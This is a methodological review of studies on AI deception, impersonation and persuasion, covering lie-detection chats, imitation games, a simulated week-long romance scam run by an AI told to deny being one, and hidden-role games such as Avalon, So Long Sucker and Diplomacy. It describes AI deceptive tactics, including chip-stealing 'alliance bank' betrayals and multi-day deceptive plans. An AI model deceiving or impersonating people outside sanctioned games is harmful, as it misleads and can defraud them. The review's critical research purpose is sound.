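Some popular tactics may have hurt players' accuracy. Players who directly accused a suspect of lying or being guilty were right in 50.6% of games, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't, though the difference was just short of statistically significant. Candussio and colleagues suggest that these players had already made up their minds and gave the suspect a chance to deny it convincingly. Asking about details of the case didn't help, possibly because both suspects knew the same facts.

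The suspects did differ in style. The one with permission to lie asked the player three times as many questions per reply (0.36 versus 0.12) and hedged in 29.8% of replies, versus 16.6% for the honest one. A simple statistical classifier using these two features, along with reply length and the number of ellipses, identified the potential liar 75.6% of the time. Just choosing the suspect who wrote fewer words was right 60.8% of the time.

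Candussio and colleagues correctly conclude that people miss a reliable signal, but the comparison favors the classifier. It learned from roughly 330 labeled games before judging the rest, while players had no training and learned the answer only after giving their verdict. The signal may also be specific to GPT-4.1 and these instructions. A good follow-up would tell half the players to watch for hedging and returned questions, then test them on another model. If they improved only with GPT-4.1, they would have learned that model's habits rather than a general way to detect lies.

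### Impersonating someone the questioner knows

Impersonation is a lie about identity, and most studies of it test whether an AI can pass for a person in general. The results vary with the model, its instructions and the test. *Who are you?* cites research in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human in 73% of games when it was told to adopt a persona. It also cites a game in which over 1.5 million players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot.

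The Personal Imitation Game is harder for the AI because it has to pass for a particular person in front of someone who knows them. The questioner chats for up to ten minutes with two players, the real person and an impersonator, and then says which one is real. All three discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid unrelated personal questions because a question about a shared memory would immediately expose the impersonator.

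The researchers first ran the game with 30 people, in ten groups of three who knew each other. Everyone played each role once. A correct guess earned the questioner and the real person $5 each, and a wrong guess earned the impersonator $10. The players gave away their identities through their writing style, personality and facts about their lives.

The researchers then built an AI to impersonate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that person's messages, and recruited 20 of the person's friends and colleagues. When the AI faced the real author, the questioners chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds. In another version, the AI faced a friend who was also pretending to be the author. Neither was the real author, so this version measured which imitation was more convincing. The questioners chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds.

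Neither result differs significantly from chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real difference. With 20 rounds, the questioners needed at least 15 correct choices to reach significance. The 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 43% to 82%, so the AI may have been indistinguishable from the author or quite easy to spot. The interval for the AI's success against friends is wider, from about 40% to 89%. All the rounds involved the same author, whose writing may be unusually easy or hard to copy.

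Other research suggests that familiarity makes a large difference. *Who are you?* cites an experiment in which a person's acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely each was to have come from that person. The AI imitations failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Researchers should therefore measure how close the questioner is to the person, as the Personal Imitation Game does by asking players to rate the emotional intensity of each relationship.

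### Pupils and their AI doubles

*Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes DoppelBot, a group impersonation game for middle-school pupils. Three to five pupils chat under code names with an equal number of AI doubles. Each double runs on GPT-4o-mini, has some facts about one pupil and copies that pupil's writing style. After 100 seconds of chat, the pupils vote on whom to remove, and a player leaves only if a majority agrees. The pupils win if they remove every AI within three rounds.

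The researchers piloted the game with 29 pupils at a school event, then ran a more detailed study at a summer camp, where pupils played on two days. Between the games, the pupils filled in worksheets on subjects such as their favourite slang, and the researchers used their answers to make the doubles more convincing.

The pupils got better at detecting the doubles with repeated exposure, even though the doubles became more personalised. At first they paid attention mainly to language, but later they made more use of what they knew about each other and their shared situation. They also exploited the AI's lack of a body. Practice and personalisation increased together, so the study can't separate their effects. The pupils may also have got to know each other better at the camp, which would help them spot impostors even if they learned nothing about AI.

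The rules make detection rates in this game easy to misread. In the first round with three pupils, each pupil faces two classmates and three AIs, so a random vote picks an AI 60% of the time. Pupils can also easily recognise their own double, since it claims to be them, so a vote for it is correct but requires no skill at detecting AI. A better measure excludes these votes and counts only accusations against the other four players. Two of those four are AIs, so chance is 50%. Researchers need to recalculate chance after each removal.

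### A week-long simulated scam

In romance-baiting scams, criminals build a friendship or romance over weeks of messages and then push the victim into a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 5 victims and 145 people who had worked in such operations. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% worked on contacting victims and building trust, mostly by text. The researchers compared an AI with human operators to see whether it could take over this work.

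The experiment received wide attention in August 2026. Prada (2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* that 46% of participants complied with the chatbot's request and 18% complied with that of "the human scammer". The figures match those in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, but the human partners were people who worked at or attended the first author's university, not scammers. They had six hours of training and took part as one of their regular work duties.

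Participants believed they were chatting with two people for a study of online relationships. One partner was an AI instructed to deny being one. Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner for seven days, and the conversations remained platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the request to invest. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 withdrew, leaving 22 for the analysis.

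Participants trusted the AI more than the human partner on the combined trust score (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection, but was not significant for reliability or a scale designed to measure online trust. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. Some described it as an attentive listener, and one found talking to it "almost addictive".

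The evidence about compliance is weaker than it may seem from the percentages. With 22 participants, 46% compliance with the AI and 18% with the human partner correspond to about 10 people and 4 people. Gressel and colleagues describe the difference as significant, but each participant received both requests, so its significance depends on how many people complied with both. In an exact test for paired data, the difference is significant only if everyone who complied with the human partner also complied with the AI (p = 0.03). If none of them did, p is 0.18.

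The AI and the human partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app and a puzzle app respectively, and used different pretexts. Some participants may simply have preferred one app, a problem that swapping the apps for half the participants would have removed. The study provides reasonable evidence that an AI can build trust over a week while posing as a person, but only a rough indication that people are more likely to do what it asks. It can't show how the AI would compare with experienced criminals, or how many people would hand over money.

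After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Few had been suspicious for long during the week, and nearly all who had doubts decided that their partner was human. Gressel and colleagues attribute the change to hindsight bias, since people may reinterpret odd moments once they know that one partner was an AI. But the question after the reveal was also easier, because participants only had to compare two partners, whereas becoming suspicious without a warning requires the idea to occur to them. Researchers can measure unprompted suspicion by asking an open question about each partner before the reveal, and only then asking which one might be an AI.

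### Does the usual human detection rate apply?

Psychologists have long found that people are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. Markowitz and Levine describe the 54.5% accuracy of the AI judges in their study as consistent with typical human performance. Small experiments are nearly useless for detecting an advantage this small over chance. If half the speakers are lying, an experiment needs about 1,200 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 54% from guessing.

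The players in RogueAI scored slightly higher, at 56.6%, but they had the easier task of choosing between a liar and an honest speaker rather than judging one speaker alone. Under the usual signal detection model, 56.6% on the easier task is equivalent to about 55% on the harder one for a judge with no bias. RogueAI is the only one of these experiments in which people tried to catch a lying AI in live chat, and its adjusted result is almost exactly the familiar human rate.

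That match could be a coincidence. Text chat removes facial expressions and tone of voice, which may not matter much, since Markowitz and Levine cite a major review that found most cues to deception faint and unreliable. Chat also lets the questioner ask follow-up questions, which a person judging a recorded or written statement can't do. An AI may show no nervousness when it lies but have verbal habits of its own. Players who know that one suspect may lie are more alert than someone chatting with a friendly stranger. These differences could push accuracy in opposite directions and happen to cancel out in one set of games.

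The impersonation and scam results can't settle whether people can catch an AI's lies, because recognising an AI is different from recognising a lie. Players in RogueAI knew that both suspects were AIs and still believed their false claims. People may also doubt a claim without wondering who is making it.

Detection rates also depend on what the questioner can check. Markowitz and Levine note that evidence and confessions are the best ways to detect deception, and both are usually missing when people judge isolated statements. They cite research in which AI judges were nearly 80% accurate on real court testimony but only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. A live experiment can give some questioners evidence, such as a log that contradicts one version of events, and see whether they use it.

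Using the 54% from the older research as the human baseline for a new experiment is therefore risky. People who catch an AI's lies 54% of the time in a chat window might catch human lies there 50% of the time, which would make the AI look like a worse liar than a person, or 65% of the time, which would make it look like a better one. The experiment needs human speakers who lie and tell the truth about the same facts as the AI, through the same interface and to questioners from the same pool.

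## Running hidden-role games with human and AI players

Hidden-role games such as Avalon and Mafia can show how well an AI lies to a group, which a one-on-one conversation can't. In a group, allies can support the AI's story and listeners can compare what they have heard.

In a six-player version of Avalon without special roles, two players are secretly evil and four are good. The evil players know each other, while the good players know only their own role. Each round, a leader proposes a party to go on a quest, and everyone discusses the proposal and votes on it. The members of an approved party then vote in secret for the quest to succeed or fail, and a single vote to fail makes it fail. The good side wins if three quests succeed. The evil side wins if three fail, or if the players reject five proposals in a row.

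In Mafia, all the players talk during the "day" and vote one player out. At "night", the mafia secretly choose a bystander to eliminate. The bystanders win by voting out every mafia member, and the mafia win by outnumbering the bystanders.

*Human vs LLM* (Tinke and von Mentlen, 2025) describes its game as social deduction, but the game tests systematic searching more than lying. Players try to identify a target by asking questions, which took GPT-4o 9 questions and people 17. GPT-4o won 63.5% of 85 games against people.

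### How many AIs, and on which side

The number of AI players determines how much of the game is between people and AIs. A six-player game has 15 pairs of players. With one AI, five of those pairs are a person and an AI, and the other ten are two people. With three AIs, nine pairs are mixed, but three are two AIs, so the result depends partly on how the AIs treat each other. Using a single AI gives the cleanest comparison with a person in the same seat, but every game then needs five people.

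Which side the AI should play depends on the research question. On the hidden side, it has to deceive people, and on the other side, it has to work out who is deceiving it. Assigning sides at random tests both skills but requires about twice as many games.

*Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, randomly assigned games of Avalon to three conditions with different numbers of AIs on the evil team. Evil teams that included an AI did far worse than all-human ones, and the team of one person and one AI did worst. The abstract doesn't give the number of games or the win rates, so readers can't tell from it how large the effect was.

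The evil team with one human and one AI came last, which suggests a problem with coordination. If the only problem were that AIs lie less well than people, the team with two AIs should have come last. Evil players have to protect each other without anyone noticing, which may be harder when a person and an AI can't predict each other's moves. The result could also be due to chance if there were few games.

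In the experiment in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, the AIs played on the good side. Fifteen groups played two games each, normally with two people on the evil side and one person and three AIs on the good side. Participants didn't know that any player was an AI. In one game, the AIs were copies of GRAIL, a system the researchers built, and in the other they were copies of OpenAI's o4-mini. The teams with GRAIL won 10 of their 15 games (67%), and the teams with o4-mini won 4 of 15 (27%; p = 0.054).

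GRAIL uses a probabilistic program, separate from its language model, to work out who is evil. The program starts from the parties, votes and quest results, and relies on a small neural network trained on over 100,000 games from Avalon websites. The language model writes GRAIL's messages. It also reads the chat, but decides only whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same. After the first round, GRAIL votes for a party only if it rates every member as more likely to be good than evil.

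A player can learn who is more likely to be evil from a quest's result alone, without reading anyone's character. A good player knows that two of the five others are evil, which leaves 10 possible pairs. Each person appears in 4 of them and so has a 40% chance of being evil. Suppose two of the others go on a quest and it fails. This rules out the 3 pairs made up entirely of people who stayed behind. Each quest member appears in 4 of the 7 remaining pairs, and each of the other three appears in 2. If evil players always vote to fail, the chance of being evil therefore rises to 57% for each quest member and falls to 29% for each of the others.

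In AI-only games, a version of GRAIL that ignored what the chat revealed about players still won 75% of the time, even with the smallest language model. Winning on the good side is therefore weak evidence that an AI can read people. The chat had more effect on GRAIL's estimates of who was evil when the evil players were human. GRAIL was also less certain who those players were, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people deceive better than language models do.

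The researchers describe GRAIL as the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study. It did win 10 of its 15 games (67%), but that result is statistically compatible with an even contest. The evil players were novices, while GRAIL had learned from more games than any person could play. No games had four people on the good side, so we can't tell whether a human team would have won more or less often than GRAIL's team.

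### Turns or free-flowing talk

Players in the GRAIL experiment spoke in turn. Taking turns gives everyone the same opportunity to talk and makes a slow model less conspicuous. But it also removes the social decision of when to speak up and when to keep quiet.

Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, built an AI that decides when to speak in Mafia. It repeatedly prompts a language model to choose between sending a message and waiting, and prompts it to write the message only if it chooses to send one. The instructions encourage the AI to talk more if it has sent less than its share of the messages, and to listen if it has sent more. Before sending a message, the AI waits one second per word to imitate typing.

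The researchers ran 21 games with 64 people. Each game had 7 to 12 players, one of which was an AI using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The AI sent 4.3 messages per day phase, compared with 4.5 for people, and timed them similarly. This probably helped it, because the players voted out had often talked the most. Its messages were less convincing because they were longer, averaging 10.7 words compared with 4.2 for people.

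In a study by Eckhaus and colleagues, players knew that one of the others was an AI, and 59.6% identified it after the game. Each player had about seven others to choose from, so random guessing would have been right about 15% of the time. Players therefore found the AI about four times as often as chance would predict, although Eckhaus and colleagues conclude from the 59.6% figure that people struggled to detect it.

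The AI won about as often as people did in the same roles. This is weak evidence about its skill, because one player in eight has limited influence on a team's result and, if roles were random, the AI was in the mafia in only about five games.

Free-flowing talk is better for studying how an AI behaves in a group chat. Having players take turns is better for studying what it says, because it prevents fast typists and talkative players from dominating. In both formats, researchers should record the number, length and timing of messages, since any of these can make a player look suspicious.

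Groups that play more than once also need new names for each game. In the AI-only Avalon games of *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), models that remembered earlier games developed reputations, and players with good reputations got 45.6% more places on teams. Eckhaus and colleagues gave people new character names each time to make it harder to recognise someone from an earlier game.

### Payment and permission to lie

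Human players should earn a bonus for the same outcome that the AI is trying to achieve. A mafia member may accept elimination to save a partner if everyone on the winning team earns £2, but has a reason to sacrifice the partner if only survivors are paid. In the second case, an AI instructed to win for its team would have a different goal from the human players.

In the GRAIL experiment, everyone received a $10 gift card whether they won or lost. That is simple and fair, but people had only the enjoyment of winning to motivate them. Some may have put less effort into lying than they would have if their pay had depended on winning.

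The rules should also specify what players may lie about. It makes sense to allow lies about roles, plans and past votes but to forbid invented emergencies and offers of real money. The AI's instructions should give it the same permission, because otherwise an AI that is reluctant to lie may look like one that lies badly. When o4-mini and the other reasoning models played evil roles in AI-only Avalon, their instructions told them to pretend to be good and keep their partner's identity secret.

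### So Long Sucker

In *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a self-published project from early 2026, Gemini 3 Flash won 70% of long games against other AIs but only 3.7% of its games against people. Of the public results, this one most strongly suggests a gap between how well AIs deceive other AIs and how well they deceive people.

The game is So Long Sucker, which the mathematician John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. It has no secret roles, but players hide their intentions. In the January edition of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, four players take turns adding coloured chips to piles, and a player whose chip matches the one below captures the pile. Players who run out of chips need another player's help to stay in the game. Only the last survivor wins, so every alliance has to end.

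The AIs first played 146 games against each other. Over the next month, members of the public completed 605 games against three AIs on a website and won 535 (88.4%). The project concluded that AI deception works on other AIs but not yet on people.

The data don't support that conclusion. One problem is that Apart Research's *Deception Scales*, a results page for the same project, lists the 70% figure under long games without chat, where Gemini couldn't have made false promises. Gemini won 90% of the long games with chat. Each figure seems to come from only ten games, because the published percentages fit 43 short, 20 medium and 10 long games for each condition (with and without chat), which add up to exactly 146. In short games, Gemini won only 9% without chat and 35% with it, so its results against people may also depend on how long those games were.

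Only about a tenth of the 6,047 sessions ended in a completed game. According to the project, people didn't leave because they were losing. Of the 2,900 who made at least one move and then left, only 20 had already been eliminated. But 98% left before anyone had been eliminated, and a player can be in a hopeless position long before then. Still, the unfinished games would have to be very different from the completed ones to reverse the result. People would have won half of all the games in which they made a move even if they had won only 42% of the ones they abandoned.

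The models, which included Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open-weight models, were not the strongest of their time either. In a comment on *So Long Sucker*, the project's post on the forum LessWrong, a reader who tried the game said that Kimi K2 kept making mistakes about who held what and announced eliminations that hadn't happened. A player that can't keep track of the board will lose even if it lies well.

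The AIs also attacked each other. When an AI captured a pile, it targeted another AI rather than the human 86% of the time. Random choice among three opponents, two of them AIs, would make that 67%, or less once one of those AIs was out. Yet 91.8% of the AIs' private notes mentioned the human, so they hadn't forgotten about that player. The project attributes people's success to this infighting and not to better detection of deception, which contradicts its main conclusion.

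Gemini's best-known trick in the AI-only games was an "alliance bank", in which it offered to look after other players' chips and then kept them. The phrase came up only seven times in about 600 games with human players, too few to judge whether the trick works on people.

People in the project's games attacked Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B roughly in proportion to how often they encountered them. Kimi K2 received 51.1% of people's attacks and had about 55% of the AI seats in the games whose line-ups the project lists, while Qwen3 received 3.9% and had about 6%. The project also suggests that an AI does best if people ignore it, since Qwen3 had the highest win rate against people (9.4%), but Qwen3's small share of attacks may just reflect its small share of seats.

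A better experiment would compare games among four people with games among three people and one AI. Players in the all-human games win 25% of the time on average, so an AI that plays as well as a person should also win about 25% of its games. The all-human games would also show how often people's false promises work on other people, and the project needs that comparison to support its conclusion.

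In 12 of the public games, people typed commands telling the AIs to ignore their instructions, such as an order to trust the red player. None of the models obeyed. Researchers running controlled experiments should decide in advance whether to allow such commands, because winning that way doesn't demonstrate social skill.

### Winning at Diplomacy without persuading people

Cicero, an AI that Meta introduced in 2022, shows how easily people can mistake strategic skill for persuasion. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and then submit their moves in secret, and their promises aren't binding. In an online league, Cicero scored over twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

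Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested whether Cicero's communication explained its success. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and Cicero won 20. Cicero was clearly strong, but its win count overstates its advantage because it held 99 of the 168 seats. It would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good.

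To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation. They counted an attempt as successful if a player made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. For Cicero, they used the plans the program had already calculated. The table shows how often attempts succeeded.

| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
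|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. But players knew they were facing a bot and had become good at identifying it by the end of a game. Some may have rejected Cicero's suggestions because they came from a bot.

Games between copies of Cicero provide further evidence that it won mainly through strategy. In 180 such games, three copies could communicate and four could not. Communication helped most when copies could send only messages about moves, but this added just 0.2 supply centres (the territories players need to win) compared with sending random messages from old games. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

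This method would also work in other games, such as Avalon. Players could privately record how they intend to vote before the discussion, then cast their real votes afterwards. Comparing the two votes would show whether an AI changed people's votes as well as their suspicions.

### Which results may be out of date

AIs have improved quickly at hidden-role games. In November 2026, Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, reported 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Mafia. Copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Elo ratings predict how often one player will beat another:

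probability of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating lead / 400))

A lead of 430 points gives Astra a 92% chance of winning.

Some plans took several days of play to work. In one game, Astra's team had to protect its leader, the Demon, who was pretending to have a good role that identifies suspects. A teammate suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them later used a power to confirm that he had been evil. This made the Demon seem like an honest investigator, and the Demon became the most trusted player at the table and won.

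No people played in these ranking games, so they don't show whether Astra could deceive people. Copies of the same model may also predict each other more easily, an advantage the mixed teams in *Secret Robot* didn't have. But the improvement is large enough to cast doubt on older results in which AIs did badly against people.

The So Long Sucker results and o4-mini's 27% win rate in Avalon are especially likely to be out of date. *Secret Robot* dates from April 2026, about five months before Astra's release, so the weak evil teams it reports may no longer be typical. Cicero's low success at persuasion is an even older result, and Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that newer AIs persuade people better than champion debaters do. Eckhaus and colleagues' finding that most people could spot the AI also needs retesting with a stronger model.

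When judging whether results apply to current models, the age of the model tested matters more than the paper's publication date. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) compared AI-only games of Secret Hitler with records of human games, which is much cheaper than recruiting live players. Models on the hidden side did not sustain their deception, and the AI games were roughly 40% shorter than the human ones. But although the paper is from 2026, one of its main models, Llama 3.1 70B, came out in 2024.

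Models that reason for longer may also use different tactics. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, evil players sometimes let early quests succeed and betrayed the team later. They did this 75% of the time at medium or high reasoning settings, compared with 36% at the low setting. Testers could miss this kind of deception in a short game because the AI is still behaving honestly when the game ends.

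### Deception when everyone expects lies

Players in a hidden-role game know that some of the others will lie, and usually how many. The games therefore test whether an AI can maintain a false story while suspicious people question it, but not whether people would question the same story from a chatbot they trusted.

Expecting lies doesn't necessarily make people good at recognising them. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked Diplomacy players to label every message they sent or received. In messages between people, players noticed only 5 of 45 deliberate lies (11%) and wrongly suspected about 7% of the other messages. The sample of lies is small, but there is little evidence here that players could tell lies from truths.

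Players' suspicions of Cicero were also unreliable. They thought 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. Yet an automated check found that Cicero broke commitments to people in 0.76% of messages, while people broke commitments to each other in 1.5%. Only about half of the broken commitments the check flagged were genuine, so these rates are imprecise. Still, they suggest that people may distrust an AI in these games for reasons unrelated to its honesty.

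Researchers also learn little from hidden-role games about how often an AI would lie without being told to, because lying is part of the task. One solution is to run a version in which lying brings no advantage. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation about gathering resources, with instructions that never mentioned deception or strategy. They classified 28.65% of messages as deceptive when the agents had compatible goals, compared with 21.65% when the agents were competing. Competition therefore can't explain all the deception that researchers count in games. Some of it may be a habit of the model, or a result of how researchers classify messages.

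Private notes can provide evidence of what an AI intended. In one So Long Sucker game, Gemini wrote privately that it should join Blue to eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue, while telling Yellow that they could both win. This example is convincing, but the project's count of 107 such contradictions in the AI-only games is not reliable. The project attributes nine of them to GPT-OSS 120B, but also reports that this model never wrote a private note.

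Researchers can gather further evidence by privately asking players whom they suspect. Mirakhor (2026), in the thesis *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, asked AI players about their beliefs during more than 8,700 games of Among Us to test whether the models deceived each other or won by other means.

Researchers can also make players less certain that someone is lying. They could tell everyone that a six-player game may have zero, one or two hidden players, and include some games in which everybody is honest. In those games, they could measure how often people accuse a truthful AI and whether they accuse truthful people as often.

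## Controlling what people believe about their partner and making the comparison fair

People may respond differently to an AI than to a person because the AI behaves differently, for example by offering more facts, or because they think it is a machine. If participants always know whether their partner is an AI, the experiment can't separate these two causes.

### The two-by-two design

Researchers separate the effect of the actual partner from the effect of the stated partner by assigning the two independently, which creates four groups. The persuasion effects in this example are made up.

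| Actual partner | Told "a person" | Told "an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 points | 7 points |
| AI | 9 points | 11 points |

If everyone were told the truth about their partner, the experiment would compare 5 for the human with 11 for the AI, so the AI would lead by 6 points. The full table shows that 4 of those points come from what the AI does, since it leads by 4 under either label. The other 2 come from the "AI" label, which adds 2 points whether the partner is a human or an AI.

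The effects of the partner and the label don't always simply add together. If the AI's effect when labeled an AI were 15 points, the AI label would add 2 points when the partner is a person and 6 when it is the AI, perhaps because people accept long messages from a machine but find them odd from a person. Detecting this kind of interaction takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average label effect of the same size.

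Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues used this design in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). Their 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or S++, an algorithm that learns from its results. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. About half of the participants received false information about whether their partner was human.

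Participants cooperated 46% of the time with the S++ algorithm and 41% with people, mainly because cooperation between people declined as the game went on. But they cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, which cancelled the algorithm's advantage when participants knew they were playing with one. This prejudice persisted through fifty rounds of play, and it also persisted among another 190 people who were told they would do better if they treated the bot like a human.

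The label also affected how the algorithm played. S++ adjusts its target payoff according to its past results. When people knew they were facing a bot, they betrayed it more often, so its target fell further and it was less likely to seek mutual cooperation. In live interaction, the effect of a label therefore includes the partner's reactions to how people treat it.

### Arguing less with a supposed AI

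An AI label can also make a partner more influential. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote every reply and argued against the participant's initial view. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. Because the partner was always an AI, these experiments cover only the bottom row of the two-by-two table.

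People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were more persuaded. The researchers measured arguing by looking for explicit disagreement, negation, words such as "but" and "however", and reasons participants gave for their own position.

Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little chance of doing so with an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable, and many described its position as hard-coded. Arguing makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe, so people who don't argue are easier to persuade.

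Further experiments support this explanation. The AI label's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner, and when participants read a message they couldn't answer. Tomaino's summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the size of the initial advantage is unclear.

Tormala and Lu explain the appeal of an AI label differently. According to Stanford (2025), they found that people were more receptive to opposing messages when told an AI had written them, because they considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. If that were the whole explanation, the label should have helped just as much with a message that nobody could answer.

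### When a human label works better

Three similar experiments did not find that an AI label made a chatbot more persuasive. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued against participants' conspiracy beliefs about COVID-19. Confidence in these beliefs fell by about 7 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 points when the researchers presented the same chatbot as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

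That comparison leaves out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, apparently about a third of those who received the human label. This matters because there was no equivalent group to remove from the AI condition. If those 87 people hadn't changed their beliefs at all, including them would cut the human label's lead from 5.9 points to about 1.7. The lead would disappear only if their confidence in the conspiracy had risen by about 5 points on average, so the direction of the result is more convincing than its size.

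In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o tried to talk 955 people out of a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief, either posing as an "expert" or openly presenting itself as an AI. The label made no significant difference to how much their belief fell. People who thought they were talking to an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary, but they didn't use significantly fewer words that connect arguments. This is some evidence that people don't generally argue less with AI, although each participant had only two rounds of chat.

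*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment that labelled the same model as ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. Participants changed their beliefs more if they thought it was a human expert, but the ChatGPT label had no such effect.

| Experiment | Human label | Topic | More persuasive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Another participant | Everyday opinions | AI |
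| Ballot and colleagues | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Human |
| Boissin and colleagues | Expert | Conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs | No clear difference |
| Goel | Expert or layperson | False political beliefs | Human expert |

The human label may matter as much as the AI label. An AI seems to benefit when it is compared with a fellow participant, but not when it is compared with someone who has relevant training. The topics also differ between these comparisons, and Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be warier of AI when their health is at stake. Researchers could test both explanations by using several human labels on the same topics. Until then, they should choose a human label that matches the people in their baseline, because calling a crowd-worker an expert adds an advantage unrelated to being human.

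*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that a model was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A scandal about one company's chatbot could therefore change an experiment's results halfway through, so it helps to run all the conditions at the same time.

### What people expect from an AI opponent

Beliefs about a partner can affect behaviour even when nobody exchanges a message. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested this with a number-guessing game called the p-beauty contest. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100. Whoever comes closest to a fraction p of the average, here two-thirds, wins £3. Tied players share the prize.

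A player who expects the others to choose at random might expect an average of about 50 and choose 33. A player who expects the others to reason this way might choose 22, and another step gives about 15. Continuing this reasoning leads to 0, which is the game's equilibrium because if everyone chooses 0, nobody can do better by choosing a different number. A low choice therefore suggests that a player expects the others to reason through many steps.

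The 72 students in the experiment chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The number choosing 0 rose from 3 (4.2%) to 11 (15.3%). Six of those 11 said they expected the models to reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize, though any number would produce the same tie if everyone chose it.

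The students always played against people first, so some may have chosen lower numbers against the models because they understood the game better by then. In three of the four sessions, they had already played several versions before the relevant game against people, and there the gap was 4.1 points and no longer statistically significant. The instructions also called the models "advanced", which may have encouraged students to expect good reasoning. The study is reasonable evidence that some people expect more rationality from an AI than from a person, but it doesn't show how much more. Barak and Costa-Gomes also report that the best strategic reasoners were especially likely to choose 0 against the models, but the paper lists 12 people in this group in one place and 17 in another.

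The models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both chose 50. Expecting them to reason well did not hurt the students' results, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. The students saw no results until the end, so the models' play could not influence the expectations that the experiment measured.

### What to tell participants

Researchers can tell participants the truth about their partner, tell them nothing, tell some of them something false, or ask them to guess.

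| Choice | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | How an openly labelled AI compares with a known person | Mixes the effects of behaviour and label |
| Tell them nothing | The effect of behaviour, if people can't tell the partners apart | People form their own suspicions |
| Tell a random half something false | The effects of behaviour and label separately | Some people won't believe it |
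| Say it could be either and record a guess | The effect of behaviour, and whether people could tell | People look for signs of AI, and their guesses aren't random |

Telling participants truthfully whether their partner is an AI is the right choice if the results will apply to chatbots that have to identify themselves, but researchers still have to decide what else to reveal. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared three kinds of disclosure in an experiment with 1,500 people, including an "AI-generated" label before the chat combined with a banner throughout it. The main finding was that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade reduces persuasion. So researchers who tell participants that the AI is trying to persuade them should say the same about the human partners, or participants will have an extra reason to resist the AI.

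Telling participants nothing about their partner doesn't guarantee blinding. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 94% of people with an AI adviser thought their adviser was an AI, as did 53% of people with a human adviser. The gap between these figures shows that people could often tell the advisers apart, although the 53% alone would look like guesswork. With H as 0.94 and F as 0.53, the formula for sensitivity in lie detection gives a d′ of about 1.5. Blinding works when people call both kinds of partner an AI equally often, even if that share is far from 50%.

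A false label is convincing only if the partner's behaviour is consistent with it. For example, a person labelled as an AI shouldn't mention eating lunch, and an AI labelled as a person may reveal what it is by answering instantly. Human partners ideally shouldn't know which label participants have seen, since they might start behaving to match it. Researchers also have to justify the deception ethically.

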